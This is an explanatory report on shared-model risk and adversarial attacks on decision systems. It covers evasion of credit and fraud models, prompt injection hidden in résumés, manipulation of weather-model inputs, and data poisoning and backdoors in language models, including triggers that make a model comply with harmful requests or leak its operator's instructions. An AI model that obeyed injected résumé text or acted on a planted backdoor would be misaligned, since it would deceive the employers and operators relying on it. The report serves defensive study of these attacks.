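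Under polyculture, where each firm uses a different model, an applicant gets a job if her highest score is above the cutoff. With many firms, almost everyone receives a lucky score somewhere, so the cutoff rises. When two applicants are equally lucky, the stronger one scores higher and is more likely to clear the raised cutoff. As the number of firms grows, the market comes close to hiring only the best applicants, even though no firm has an accurate model. This doesn't happen when all the firms share one model, because each applicant then gets the same score, with the same error, everywhere.

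The same number of people get jobs under monoculture and polyculture, but under monoculture everyone hired works for their first-choice firm, because an applicant whom the shared model rates highly receives offers from every firm. In one simulation with 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 openings, firms under polyculture hired almost only high-value applicants, but those applicants more often ended up at firms they ranked lower.

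Peng and Garg also found that people who send many applications gain more under polyculture, because each independent evaluation gives them another chance. A forger gains in the same way if there is no fixed limit on how many applicants can be accepted. If 20 insurers' models each miss 5% of ordinary forgeries independently, a person who submits a forgery to all 20 has a 64% chance that at least one accepts it. With one shared model the chance is 5%, but all 20 insurers accept a forgery that the model misses. The expected number of acceptances is therefore one in both cases, and monoculture helps only those who want to repeat a success across many insurers.

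### The case for a shared model

Critics of monoculture in hiring worry mainly about people whom every employer rejects. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes monoculture as a severe bottleneck on access to opportunity. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines this and other objections and concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than the critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that showed how sharing a ranking can backfire.

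They argue that sharing an algorithm may change which candidates miss out but not how many, because the number of jobs stays the same. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job either way. A candidate can miss out under polyculture even if all 90 algorithms rank her second, as long as each ranks a different person first.

This argument applies poorly to insurance claims. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it fails if each firm accepts everyone above a fixed score, and many fraud systems work roughly that way. The insurer in the motor example pays every small claim with a score below 30, however many there are. A forgery that succeeds at one insurer can also succeed at nineteen more, whereas a hired candidate is no longer available to other firms. Hedden and Raghavan contrast hiring with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor.

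Hedden and Raghavan also consider gaming, which means raising one's score without becoming a better candidate. An earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan suggests that a single test encourages gaming, because gaming raises a candidate's score a lot on one test, while real improvement raises it modestly on every test. But under polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, a candidate might choose one firm and game its algorithm alone. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that sharing one algorithm can either increase or reduce gaming. An attacker makes a similar choice, but he can usually collect from every institution where the trick works, while a candidate can take only one job, so a single shared test is more attractive to the attacker.

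Hedden and Raghavan's strongest argument is that a shared system can be an ensemble, which merges several models' outputs into one, for example by averaging their scores. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The standard deviation was 1 for the candidates' true values and 0.5 for the models' errors. Firms sharing an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate models came close behind, and firms sharing a single ordinary model did worst. The ensemble did best because every decision used all the firms' information.

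An ensemble's resistance to attack would depend heavily on how it combines scores. If a forged application raises one model's score by 40 points and leaves 19 others unchanged, the average rises by only two points. Hedden and Raghavan also describe an ensemble that uses each candidate's highest score. This method works well in Peng and Garg's model as the number of algorithms grows, but an attacker would need to fool only one of them. Even an average offers less protection if the attacker can test inputs on the whole ensemble, or if one supplier's outage stops all its models at once.

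Hedden and Raghavan doubt that institutions could build such ensembles cheaply. Someone would have to collect the information that each firm now gathers for itself, and reproducing the judgement of every hiring manager might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. They also have doubts about polyculture, because separate models often learn from overlapping data and so make some of the same mistakes. The size of that overlap determines how much of the advantage in Peng and Garg's model would remain in practice.

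Peng and Garg's result also requires very large errors to be rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later proof by Peng and Garg that if such errors are common enough, polyculture loses its advantage and, with many firms, comes to resemble a lottery. A successful attack produces a similar error by giving a worthless application an extremely high score at one firm. The proof concerns random errors rather than deliberate ones, but it suggests that independent evaluation by many firms can fail to screen out bad applications when any one firm can be badly wrong.

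Hedden and Raghavan largely agree with critics that a group sharing a single record of past results may stop trying an option after a run of bad luck, and so never learn that it was good. They modelled this as a repeated choice between two options with unknown rewards, where everyone picks whichever has done better so far. Over a long enough period, groups with separate records are more likely to produce the evidence needed to identify the better option.

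If insurers investigate only the claims that a fraud model flags, they learn little about forgeries among the rest. Twenty insurers with different models would investigate different claims, and might discover a forgery technique that a single shared model would keep missing. Randomly auditing unflagged claims is a more direct solution, and insurers that share a model can do this too.

None of these three analyses models a deliberate attack on the decision system or a sudden change in conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan set shocks aside to show that monoculture can do harm in normal operation. In Peng and Garg's model, errors are random and applicants do not try to cause them. Hedden and Raghavan mention crop failure and computer security only as analogies, and the gaming they discuss is by ambitious job candidates. Their defence of monoculture is a reasonable answer to claims about exclusion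 and accuracy in hiring, but it does not address the attacker's £1,000,000 profit.

### Similar systems in a financial panic

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use game theory to study how AI affects financial stability, focusing on sudden shocks. They find that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses in the system, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash. This happens because AI systems process information well, rely on common data and act quickly, in situations where each investor's best move depends on what the others do. Quiet periods may become calmer even as crises get worse, much as in the variance example.

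Their model is a global game, in which each player receives a slightly different signal about the state of the world and must guess how the others will act. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues in the European Central Bank's series, uses a related game about a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. An investor who withdraws receives 1, while one who stays receives up to 2θ, where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. Early withdrawals reduce the amount left for those who stay, because the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1.

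If nobody else withdraws, staying is better whenever θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 all withdraw, θ must be just over 0.75 before staying is worthwhile. Between those values, an investor does best by doing what the others do. When investors see θ only through noisy private signals, theory predicts a single threshold, about 0.57 for these numbers according to the paper's formula. Everyone whose signal is below the threshold withdraws, so investors can ruin a fund that would have been sound if they had stayed.

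More precise signals make the run more abrupt. Suppose θ falls from 0.59 to 0.55. If signals can be wrong by up to 0.1, the average share of investors who withdraw rises from 41% to 61%. If signals can be wrong by only 0.01, the share rises from 0% to 100%.

Sharing data adds another danger. If every investor's system reads the same data feed and somebody falsifies it by 0.04, all their signals fall together, and investors who trust the feed can run on a fund whose investments have not changed. Danielsson and Uthemann consider misinformation as a possible trigger for a crisis. Their work is closer to the security problem than the hiring models are, because an attacker could cause damage by planting false information that investors' systems act on.

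Anand and colleagues also tested whether similar AI systems act alike. They replaced the 30 active investors with copies of one language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, gave them identical instructions and minimized the randomness of their answers. When θ was clearly low or high, the copies agreed. In the middle range, where the best choice depends on what the others do, their predictions of one another's choices differed, and only some of them withdrew. When each copy received its own noisy signal instead, they coordinated around the threshold that theory predicts.

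By contrast, investors run by Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method, coordinated closely even in the middle range. When the fund could default, they withdrew too often, because occasional losses during training had taught them to avoid staying even when staying was better on average.

These experiments weaken the assumption that a shared model always produces shared actions. They are less informative about a shared vulnerability, because the copies of the model made different choices where their instructions gave no clear reason to prefer either option, whereas a well-made forgery or a falsified data feed pushes every copy in the same direction. The experiments also used only one language model, in a highly simplified market.

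Models of this kind can show that a danger is possible and which quantities it depends on, but not how large those quantities are. The variance formula holds whether r is 0.1 or 0.9, and the attacker's arithmetic does not establish what it costs to get past a real insurer's fraud model. The models also do not establish whether staff would notice the errors and stop relying on the system in time.

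Researchers can measure some of these quantities by testing real models, but financial crises provide much less data. In his slides *AI and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson (2024) says that crises occur one year in 43 and that each is unique in its details. He also warns that public authorities may come to depend on the same AI systems as the firms they supervise, and so fail to see the resulting weaknesses until it is too late.

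## Experiments that change what a model is shown

The calculation about twenty insurers assumed that getting past one model costs an attacker £1,000,000. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how hard this is. Researchers usually train a model on public data, alter the records they show it, and count how many of its answers change. Success rates range from almost 0% to 100% and depend heavily on which parts of a record the attacker can alter.

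### Evasion as a search

An attacker who wants to evade a model searches for an altered input that meets three conditions. The model must give the answer he wants, the change must stay within a set budget, and the altered input must be one that could occur in reality. If x is the original input and f the model, he looks for an x′ such that

f(x′) = the wanted answer, d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and x′ is a possible case.

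Here d measures the size of the change and ε is the budget. In most experiments, the budget limits how much the input numbers can change, not how much money the attacker can spend.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.20, and an applicant scores 0.26. Each extra £1,000 of stated income lowers her score by 0.004, and each £1,000 reduction in the loan she requests lowers it by 0.01. She can get to 0.20 by overstating her income by £15,000, by asking for £6,000 less, or by combining the two. A real model has more fields and less regular effects, but the task is still to find changes that bring the score down to the threshold.

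In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internal workings. He can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change in each field would move the score. He changes the fields slightly in the direction that helps him most, reduces any change that exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats. In a black-box attack, he sees only the model's answers, so he submits variations and keeps the ones that help. He can also train a substitute model on similar data and develop an attack against it that may also work on the real one.

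### What a borrower can change

An attacker can change each pixel of a photograph independently, and almost any small change leaves a valid picture. An attacker has less freedom to change a loan record. The table shows an invented application for a loan at 12% a year.

| Field | Value | What the applicant can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual income | £32,000 | Overstate it, if the lender does not ask for proof |
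| Purpose of loan | Home repairs | Pick another purpose from the list |
| Amount and term | £10,000 over 36 months | Ask for less, or for longer |
| Monthly instalment | £332.14 | Nothing directly, because it follows from the amount, rate and term |
| Open and total credit accounts | 6 and 11 | Nothing, because a credit bureau supplies them |

If the applicant changes the term to 60 months, the instalment must fall to £222.44. A record with the new term and the old instalment is inconsistent, and a simple check could reject it before the model scores it. Similarly, the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. An attack borrowed from image research doesn't account for such rules, and may produce a loan with a term that is partly 36 months and partly 60.

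### Attacks on credit models

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues adapted three attacks from image research to a German data set of 1,000 loan applications. They targeted a gradient boosting model, the type that British financial firms reported most often in 2024. They applied the attacks to the 82 risky applications in their test data that the model had correctly refused.

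The original attacks never worked because they stopped once the estimated risk fell below 50%, while the model refused anyone above 19.2%. With the threshold set to 19.2%, all three attacks succeeded every time, although 87% of the values altered in one of them were unrealistic. The success rate stayed at 100% when the researchers allowed only realistic values and froze four fields, including age and credit history.

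One application needed only a single change, to the status of the applicant's current account, which cut its risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. The researchers assumed that applicants could alter this field. A bank that can look at the account would probably catch the lie.

They also tested the method on a working fraud-detection system, which they did not identify. They used a substitute model to prepare 44 altered fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to the live system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, but automatically accepted only six, or 13.6%. With a sample this small, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. The result is still one of the more informative in the field because a business actually relied on the system.

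*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) later compared models more systematically. It attacked neural networks of five designs and required every altered record to obey the rules of its data set. On a credit data set of 1.2 million requests, all five designs were between 66% and 70% accurate before the attack. Under attack, the accuracy of four designs fell below 8%, while that of the fifth fell to 54%. A lender comparing only their ordinary accuracy could not have told which design would withstand the attack.

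The same attack hardly affected the benchmark's malware detectors, which lost at most two percentage points. The data set's rules link most of the 24,222 features in each record, so an attacker has little freedom. Vulnerability therefore varies widely between uses, even among similar kinds of model.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rules of an experiment can change its result. The researchers attacked a neural network trained on loans from Lending Club, a US lender, using a test set of roughly 26,800 loans. When the attack ignored the rules and the researchers discarded impossible records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful alterations remained. The number of valid successes rose to 2,832 when they made the attack recalculate the instalment after every step and change only the fields a borrower controls.

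The first attack changed many predictions, but almost all of them were for impossible loans. Anyone who had only filtered out those loans would have wrongly concluded that the model was nearly safe. The second attack lowered the network's score from 0.308 to 0.105 on a measure of how well a model ranks likely defaulters. Random guessing would score about 0.20 on these loans.

Online card payments gave the opposite result. In a test set of about 11,800 payments, an attack that kept the categories valid succeeded 94 times, but just four times when the attacker could change only the fields he controlled. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the loan model's reliance on fields that borrowers fill in, whereas the payment model drew much of its evidence from data that a fraudster cannot edit.

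Zeng and colleagues count any changed prediction as a success in these totals, so some of the 2,832 may be good borrowers whom the attack made look bad. A saboteur might want that result, but no applicant would.

The damage also depends on the type of model. A black-box attack in the same benchmark changed 2,797 of the neural network's loan predictions but only 290 of those made by a gradient boosting model. This is only mildly reassuring for insurers and banks that use gradient boosting, because the boosted model's ranking of borrowers still fell to roughly the level of random guessing. The attack could also alter every field, so neither count measures what a real borrower could achieve.

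Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, found more moderate damage on another set of Lending Club loans. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random defaulter. White-box attacks on six fields, including income, loan purpose and postcode, reduced that chance from 90.4% to 86.2% for logistic regression, a traditional scoring method. The model also predicted about 7% fewer defaults.

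Even this may overstate what applicants could get away with. The attack could change each numerical field by up to a tenth of its range. If the highest income in the data were $250,000, it could add about $25,000 to the stated income of someone earning the median of $64,000. A lender that asked for a payslip would notice. But one of the six fields is the applicant's credit card balance, which she could lower honestly by paying off some of her debt.

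Developers now offer foundation models for tables, such as TabPFN and TabICL, which classify a new record by comparing it with labelled examples supplied at the same time. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that both resisted evasion poorly. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared each attack with random noise of the same size. On one set of network traffic, the attack evaded a gradient boosting model 65% of the time, and noise alone did so 26% of the time. On another, large amounts of noise evaded TabICL almost as often as a designed attack did. Without that comparison, errors caused by a model's instability can be mistaken for the effect of a clever attack. The experiment let the attack change every field, so it does not show that the altered traffic could exist.

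### Card fraud, where every attempt counts

Many black-box attacks are designed for attackers who can practise without consequences. For a card fraudster, every attempt is a real payment, and he may lose the use of the card if one is refused. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed around this problem. A program chooses the details that a fraudster controls, such as the amount, and learns by trial and error which choices get payments accepted.

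Fraud models also use the history of the card and the payment terminal, for example how much the customer usually spends. In the hardest version of the experiment, the attacker knew neither history. The table gives the share of fraudulent payments that succeeded on simulated data. For comparison, the last column shows the best result from imitating genuine payments.

| Fraud model | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Imitation |
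| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

Before the attack, the neural network caught 81% of ordinary fraud and the random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 82%. The attacker learned to beat the network within a few hundred payments but learned very little about the forest. If he lost a card with every refusal, 4,000 attempts would use up about 2,880 cards against the forest and 120 against the network.

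The forest did worse on real European card payments from 2013. An attacker who controlled a quarter of the fields averaged a 69% success rate over 4,000 attempts. That figure is hard to interpret because the public data set disguises what most fields mean, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the attacker controlled. Their simulated bank also never updated its model or investigated a run of suspicious payments, though a real bank might well do so long before 4,000 attempts.

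In image research, an alteration usually has to be too small for a person to notice. Lunghi and colleagues point out that card fraudsters don't face this limit, because investigators see only the few payments that the system rates most suspicious. The same reasoning applies well beyond cards. In the motor example, a small claim with a low fraud score could look absurd to a person and still be paid.

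### From loans to insurance claims

*Adversarial AI in Insurance* (2023) applies the idea of evasion to property and casualty insurers. The experiments above used loans and card payments, so they are relevant to insurance only by analogy, but they suggest what to look for.

The motor claimant controls her photographs and written account but not the insurer's other records. If the fraud score depends mostly on those records, she is like the card fraudster who could change only a few useful fields. If it depends mostly on the damage estimate and her own account, she is closer to the Lending Club borrower. An insurer could test this by changing only the claimant's material and measuring how much the score moves.

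Attackers also get fewer attempts in insurance. A driver who made 300 claims in her own name would attract attention whatever the model's score. A gang with many policies, or a garage that submits claims for its customers, could try more often. Insurers may therefore be better protected against a dishonest individual than against an organised group, even if the same model scores both.

### Instructions inside a job application

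Attacks on language models need much less calculation. An employer might ask a model to score a résumé against a job description. *ResumeShield* (2026) locates the weakness where the applicant's text reaches the model as an instruction instead of as material to judge. Hiding the text, for instance by printing it in the background colour, only keeps human readers from noticing it.

This is prompt injection, and it makes two of the three conditions for evasion easy to meet. Nearly any sentence could appear in a résumé, so the added text doesn't have to match other entries the way an instalment must match the loan. The size of the change hardly matters, because the applicant writes the whole document. The main constraint is that someone at the company may open the file and notice the added text.

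*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on language models, tested three types of injected text. One tells the model to make a favourable decision. Another falsely claims that someone in authority has waived the requirements. The subtlest lowers the standard of proof so that the model accepts loosely related experience. It may be the hardest to screen out because it never mentions the result the applicant wants and resembles guidance a real recruiter might give.

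Applicants can also hide false information, rather than instructions, in their resumes. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) distinguishes the two, and gives concealed lists of skills and invented experience as examples of hidden data. Such a list can fool even an older program that only counts keywords, so employers were exposed to this problem before language models and would still be exposed if the models ignored every hidden instruction.

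Researchers can measure the effect of an injection by giving the model the same résumés with and without the added text. Suppose a model shortlists 30 of 100 weak résumés without the injection and 75 with it. The attack is responsible for 45 of those 75. Weak résumés make the better test because strong ones might be shortlisted anyway. The result applies only to the model and instructions tested, since a supplier's update or a differently worded request from the employer could increase or reduce the effect.

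The same weakness can arise wherever a language model assesses a document written by someone with a stake in the result, such as a research paper or an insurance claim. Repeating a successful injection at every employer that uses the same screening product takes almost no effort.

### False storms and hidden storms

Weather forecasts are a useful test of evasion because many organisations act on them at once. Authorities order evacuations based on them, airlines and power companies plan around them, and insurers can use them to prepare for claims. Forecasters also depend on data from many countries, some of which are not on friendly terms with each other.

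In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that they describe as more accurate than the best traditional medium-range system. GenCast takes two consecutive snapshots of the atmosphere and predicts the next one, 12 hours later. It forecasts further ahead by using its own predictions as input. Each snapshot in the experiment contained more than five million values, such as temperature and wind speed, at 65,160 points around the globe.

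Because the weather isn't measured at exactly those points, forecasting centres estimate the values by combining observations with their previous short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation. Satellites supply about 90% of the data. Both the observations and the earlier forecast contain errors, so an attacker can hide small changes in the natural noise of every snapshot.

The attack starts from a target, such as the highest possible wind speed around London in two days. It calculates how each value in the two snapshots affects that forecast, nudges the values towards the target, and shrinks the changes to stay within the allowed limit. It does this 50 times. GenCast produces each prediction by removing random noise in 40 steps, so calculating the effect of each value exactly would take too much computation. Imgrund and colleagues approximated it with two steps, which worked much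 better than earlier methods that used one.

The researchers based the noise budget on how much noise a single satellite could add. About 100 satellites contribute to the European forecasting centre's data, so an average one accounts for more than 1% of the observation error. The researchers capped the added noise well below this, at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the error in the short-range forecast.

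Their summary describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. The experiment made minute changes to values across the whole grid and limited their overall size, so the percentage refers to the amount of noise, not the number of altered observations.

Imgrund and colleagues tried to create false forecasts of extremes at 100 places chosen from the world's 1,000 largest population centres, at random times in 2022. They counted a forecast as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold based on the top 1% of historical deviations. The table shows averages and the chance that a statistical test would detect an attack just strong enough to produce a false extreme.

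| Forecast | Noise needed for a false extreme | Change at the full 0.25% | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 111 km/h faster | 3.1% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6°C warmer | 3.0% |
| Rainfall over 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm more | 0.2% |

The attack could also hide real disasters. The researchers altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of Cyclone Amphan, which hit South Asia in 2020, and the forecast rain disappeared from the target region. The storm instead appeared to drop its rain over the sea, which a forecaster might find believable. They also shifted the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Their attempt to hide the European heat wave of 2006 was less convincing, because the altered forecast showed summer temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea. A person would probably have questioned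 that forecast, although the attacker could have chosen a more plausible target.

The detection test missed nearly all the attacks, even though it gave the defender a large advantage by treating the normal amount of noise as constant and exactly known. But it measured only the total amount of noise. A test designed to recognise the particular pattern of changes, or to compare one satellite with its neighbours, might do better, so the low detection rates do not prove that the attack is undetectable.

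Other researchers have successfully attacked weather models with different methods. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) steered forecasts for chosen locations while keeping the altered data close to the original. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) also found AI weather models highly vulnerable to changes in their starting data. The weakness is therefore unlikely to be specific to GenCast.

It is much less certain that anyone could carry out the attack on a working forecast. Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished snapshot, whereas a hostile satellite operator controls only some of the observations that go into it. Before the snapshot existed, he would have to predict how the forecasting centre would combine his data with everyone else's. Forecasts are also updated regularly, so he would need to keep the forecast wrong until people had acted on it.

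The attacker also needs access to the model's internal workings. Imgrund and colleagues consider this realistic because developers have published many leading weather models. Without that access, an attacker would have to learn from the model's forecasts alone. A thousand attempts, which is few for a black-box attack, would take about 500 days at one every 12 hours. The researchers conclude that the method suits a government better than an ordinary criminal.

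### What the laboratory leaves out

Experimenters often give the simulated attacker knowledge that a real one would have to steal or guess. These white-box tests are useful to a defender, since secrets leak and a model that survives a well-informed attacker will probably survive a worse-informed one. But they are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in practice, because a fraudster seldom knows the exact threshold. Cartella and colleagues' attacks failed completely until the researchers knew it.

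Most experiments end when the model gives its answer, but an organisation using the model may then ask for a payslip, send an inspector or telephone a former employer. These checks help only if they apply to cases the model has approved.

The experiments also leave out the penalty for failure. Suppose a forged motor claim is worth £2,400 and succeeds 13.6% of the time, the rate in Cartella and colleagues' live test. The forger makes a profit on average only if a failed attempt costs him less than about £378, including the risk of prosecution. At the 97% success rate that Lunghi and colleagues reached against a neural network, that threshold rises to £77,600. An attack that usually fails may therefore be unprofitable for customers who use their own names and can be prosecuted, but profitable for someone abroad using stolen identities.

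Laboratory results can also overstate how secure the defender is. Lunghi and colleagues used the same settings for every data set, while a determined criminal would tune the attack to the target. Real attackers can also bribe an employee, forge the payslip as well as the income figure, or wait months between attempts. Most published experiments use public data and models built for the purpose, so an insurer can learn from them which weaknesses to test for, but has to attack its own system to find out whether it has them.

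## Experiments that corrupt or copy the trained model

An attacker who corrupts a trained model can make many later attacks easy, and one who copies it can prepare attacks in private. Someone who only edits inputs, such as a photograph or a loan application, has to repeat the work for each case. NIST classifies attacks on models by the attacker's goals and access. The table lists the classes most relevant to decision systems.

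| Class | Where the attacker gets in | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability poisoning | Training data | The model becomes inaccurate in general |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | Wrong answers for a few chosen cases |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training data | Wrong answers for any case with the trigger |
| Model poisoning | The model file, or updates to it | Any of the above |
| Model extraction | The query interface | The model is unchanged, but the attacker has a copy |

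The term "availability poisoning" is slightly misleading, because the ruined model still returns scores. An insurer using it would experience an integrity failure. Staff can usually detect this attack because ordinary accuracy figures fall sharply, whereas targeted poisoning and backdoors can leave those figures almost unchanged.

### A fraud model that learns from its own mistakes

Suppose an insurer's fraud model uses only the size of a claim. It sets its threshold halfway between the average of past claims recorded as genuine and the average of those recorded as fraudulent. The records contain 20 genuine claims averaging £1,000 and 20 fraudulent ones averaging £3,000, so the insurer pays any claim below £2,000. It records every paid claim as genuine and recalculates the threshold each month.

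A gang now submits five false claims a month, each £50 below the current threshold.

| Month | Each false claim | Average "genuine" claim afterwards | New threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £1,950 | £1,190 | £2,095 |
| 2 | £2,045 | £1,333 | £2,166 |
| 3 | £2,116 | £1,444 | £2,222 |

After three months, the model approves claims that it would have refused at the start. The gang did not need access to the records, because the insurer's own system labelled the false claims as genuine. Honest claims slow the drift. If 20 more arrive each month, also averaging £1,000, the threshold rises only to £2,078. A real model has many inputs, so its boundary can move for one garage's customers without moving for everyone else.

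Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated this kind of attack on bank transfers. They added artificial frauds to two data sets of genuine bank transactions. The simulated attacker controlled 30 customers' accounts and designed payments to resemble each victim's usual behaviour. He tried them on his own imitation of the bank's fraud detector and submitted only those that passed. If the real detector accepted them too, they entered its training data as legitimate, and he could gradually steal larger amounts.

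An attacker who knew everything about the detector stole up to €1 million without being noticed. Attackers with partial or no knowledge were caught between 55% and 91% of the time, but often late, and average thefts still ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, depending on the set-up. These totals include frauds that succeeded before the bank had retrained its model, so they overstate what poisoning alone contributed.

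NIST considers poisoning difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it lists all involve systems that kept learning from material supplied by outsiders after release. An insurer that retrains once a year, using only claims that staff have investigated, gives a gang much less opportunity to poison its model.

### One false record

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested what happens when an attacker can edit the labelled examples that TabPFN and TabICL, two foundation models for tables, use for each prediction. Alparslan replaced one of at most 2,400 examples with an exact copy of the case to be decided, but with the wrong label.

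On average across 30 data sets, one false copy reversed 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three false copies reversed nearly all of them. Copies with the correct label reversed almost none, so the false label caused the reversals.

On a credit data set, the models resisted one false copy much better but failed to resist a few more. These percentages are based on about 40 cases for each model.

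| False copies | Predictions reversed, TabICL | Predictions reversed, TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 15% |
| 2 | 20% | 39% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% |

The attack hardly affected the models' performance on other cases, so a bank that monitored only overall accuracy would miss it.

Conventional models trained on the same altered data varied widely in how vulnerable they were. Across the 30 data sets, one false copy reversed 98.7% of the correct predictions made by a random forest, 52% of those made by CatBoost (a gradient boosting program), and 1.8% of those made by logistic regression. Logistic regression fits a single set of weights to all the records, which probably explains why one record had so little influence. It was also the least accurate of the models before the attack.

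The attacker needs to know the details of the target case and be able to write to the table of examples. An employee who records loan outcomes and has applied for a loan herself could do both. If the model reads the table live, she could delete the false record after the decision. A simple search for duplicates found every false copy in the experiment and flagged 2% of cases when there was no attack. But it would miss a false record that differed slightly from the target.

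There is less evidence on insurance data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, mentions an experiment that randomly changed labels in insurance fraud data and in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.3% to 65.1%, but a result on images is weak evidence about insurance claims. Such a large drop would also be easy to notice.

### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

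Developers train language models on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, so attacking a larger model, which trains on more text, would require far more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

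The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They trained each model on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, though some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs.

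The researchers then gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. The attack did not work with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that text would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

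This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the greater amount of clean text. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the planted response.

The main experiment used gibberish output, a fairly harmless behaviour, because it was easy to measure. A fraudster would gain nothing from gibberish, and an insurer would soon notice it. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller data set) to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

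The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. More complicated behaviours might require more than 250 documents.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a kind of poisoning that needs no trigger. The researchers inserted comments into public discussions in the training text to make models prefer one named option over another. When these comments made up 0.1% of the text, a model with 65 million parameters chose the promoted option 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. Training the model to follow instructions reduced this difference from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points, or about 40% of the original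 effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained after the same kind of training.

This result is encouraging for larger models, though even 1.3 billion parameters is small by current standards. The attack also fits a commercial motive better than making a model produce gibberish does, because a company might want a model to recommend its products.

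*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how corrupted training text harms a model's general ability to predict clean text. It relates the harm to the share of text that is corrupted, and finds that a model's sensitivity to corruption also depends on its size and how long it has trained. The near-constant number of poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments therefore applies to planting a specific response to a trigger, and may not hold for other kinds of poisoning.

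### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the motor insurer tests its damage model on 10,000 photographs, and the model's estimates are far too high whenever it detects a particular sticker. If none of the photographs shows the sticker, the model scores the same as it would without the fault. If five do, its measured accuracy falls by at most 0.05 percentage points. Ordinary tests measure average performance on typical cases, but the attacker chooses when to use the sticker.

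A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input, rather than a visible mark or an odd phrase. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used this kind of trigger to make a language model reveal its operator's confidential instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built from a clean base, a difference too small to give a customer any reason to investigate.

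Inspecting the training data may not help either. NIST cites research showing that defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without making assumptions about the attack. For example, a good fraud model should learn to rate a garage's claims as low-risk if its past claims have nearly always been honest, but the records alone do not show whether the garage plans to exploit that rating later.

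### Faults inherited from a downloaded model

An attacker without access to anyone's training data can still publish a compromised model on a public website and wait for organisations to download it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that some model files can run malicious code when opened. The SafeTensors file format prevents this but cannot show whether the model has learned a harmful behaviour. Digital signatures can confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but few developers use them, and a dishonest publisher can sign a file too.

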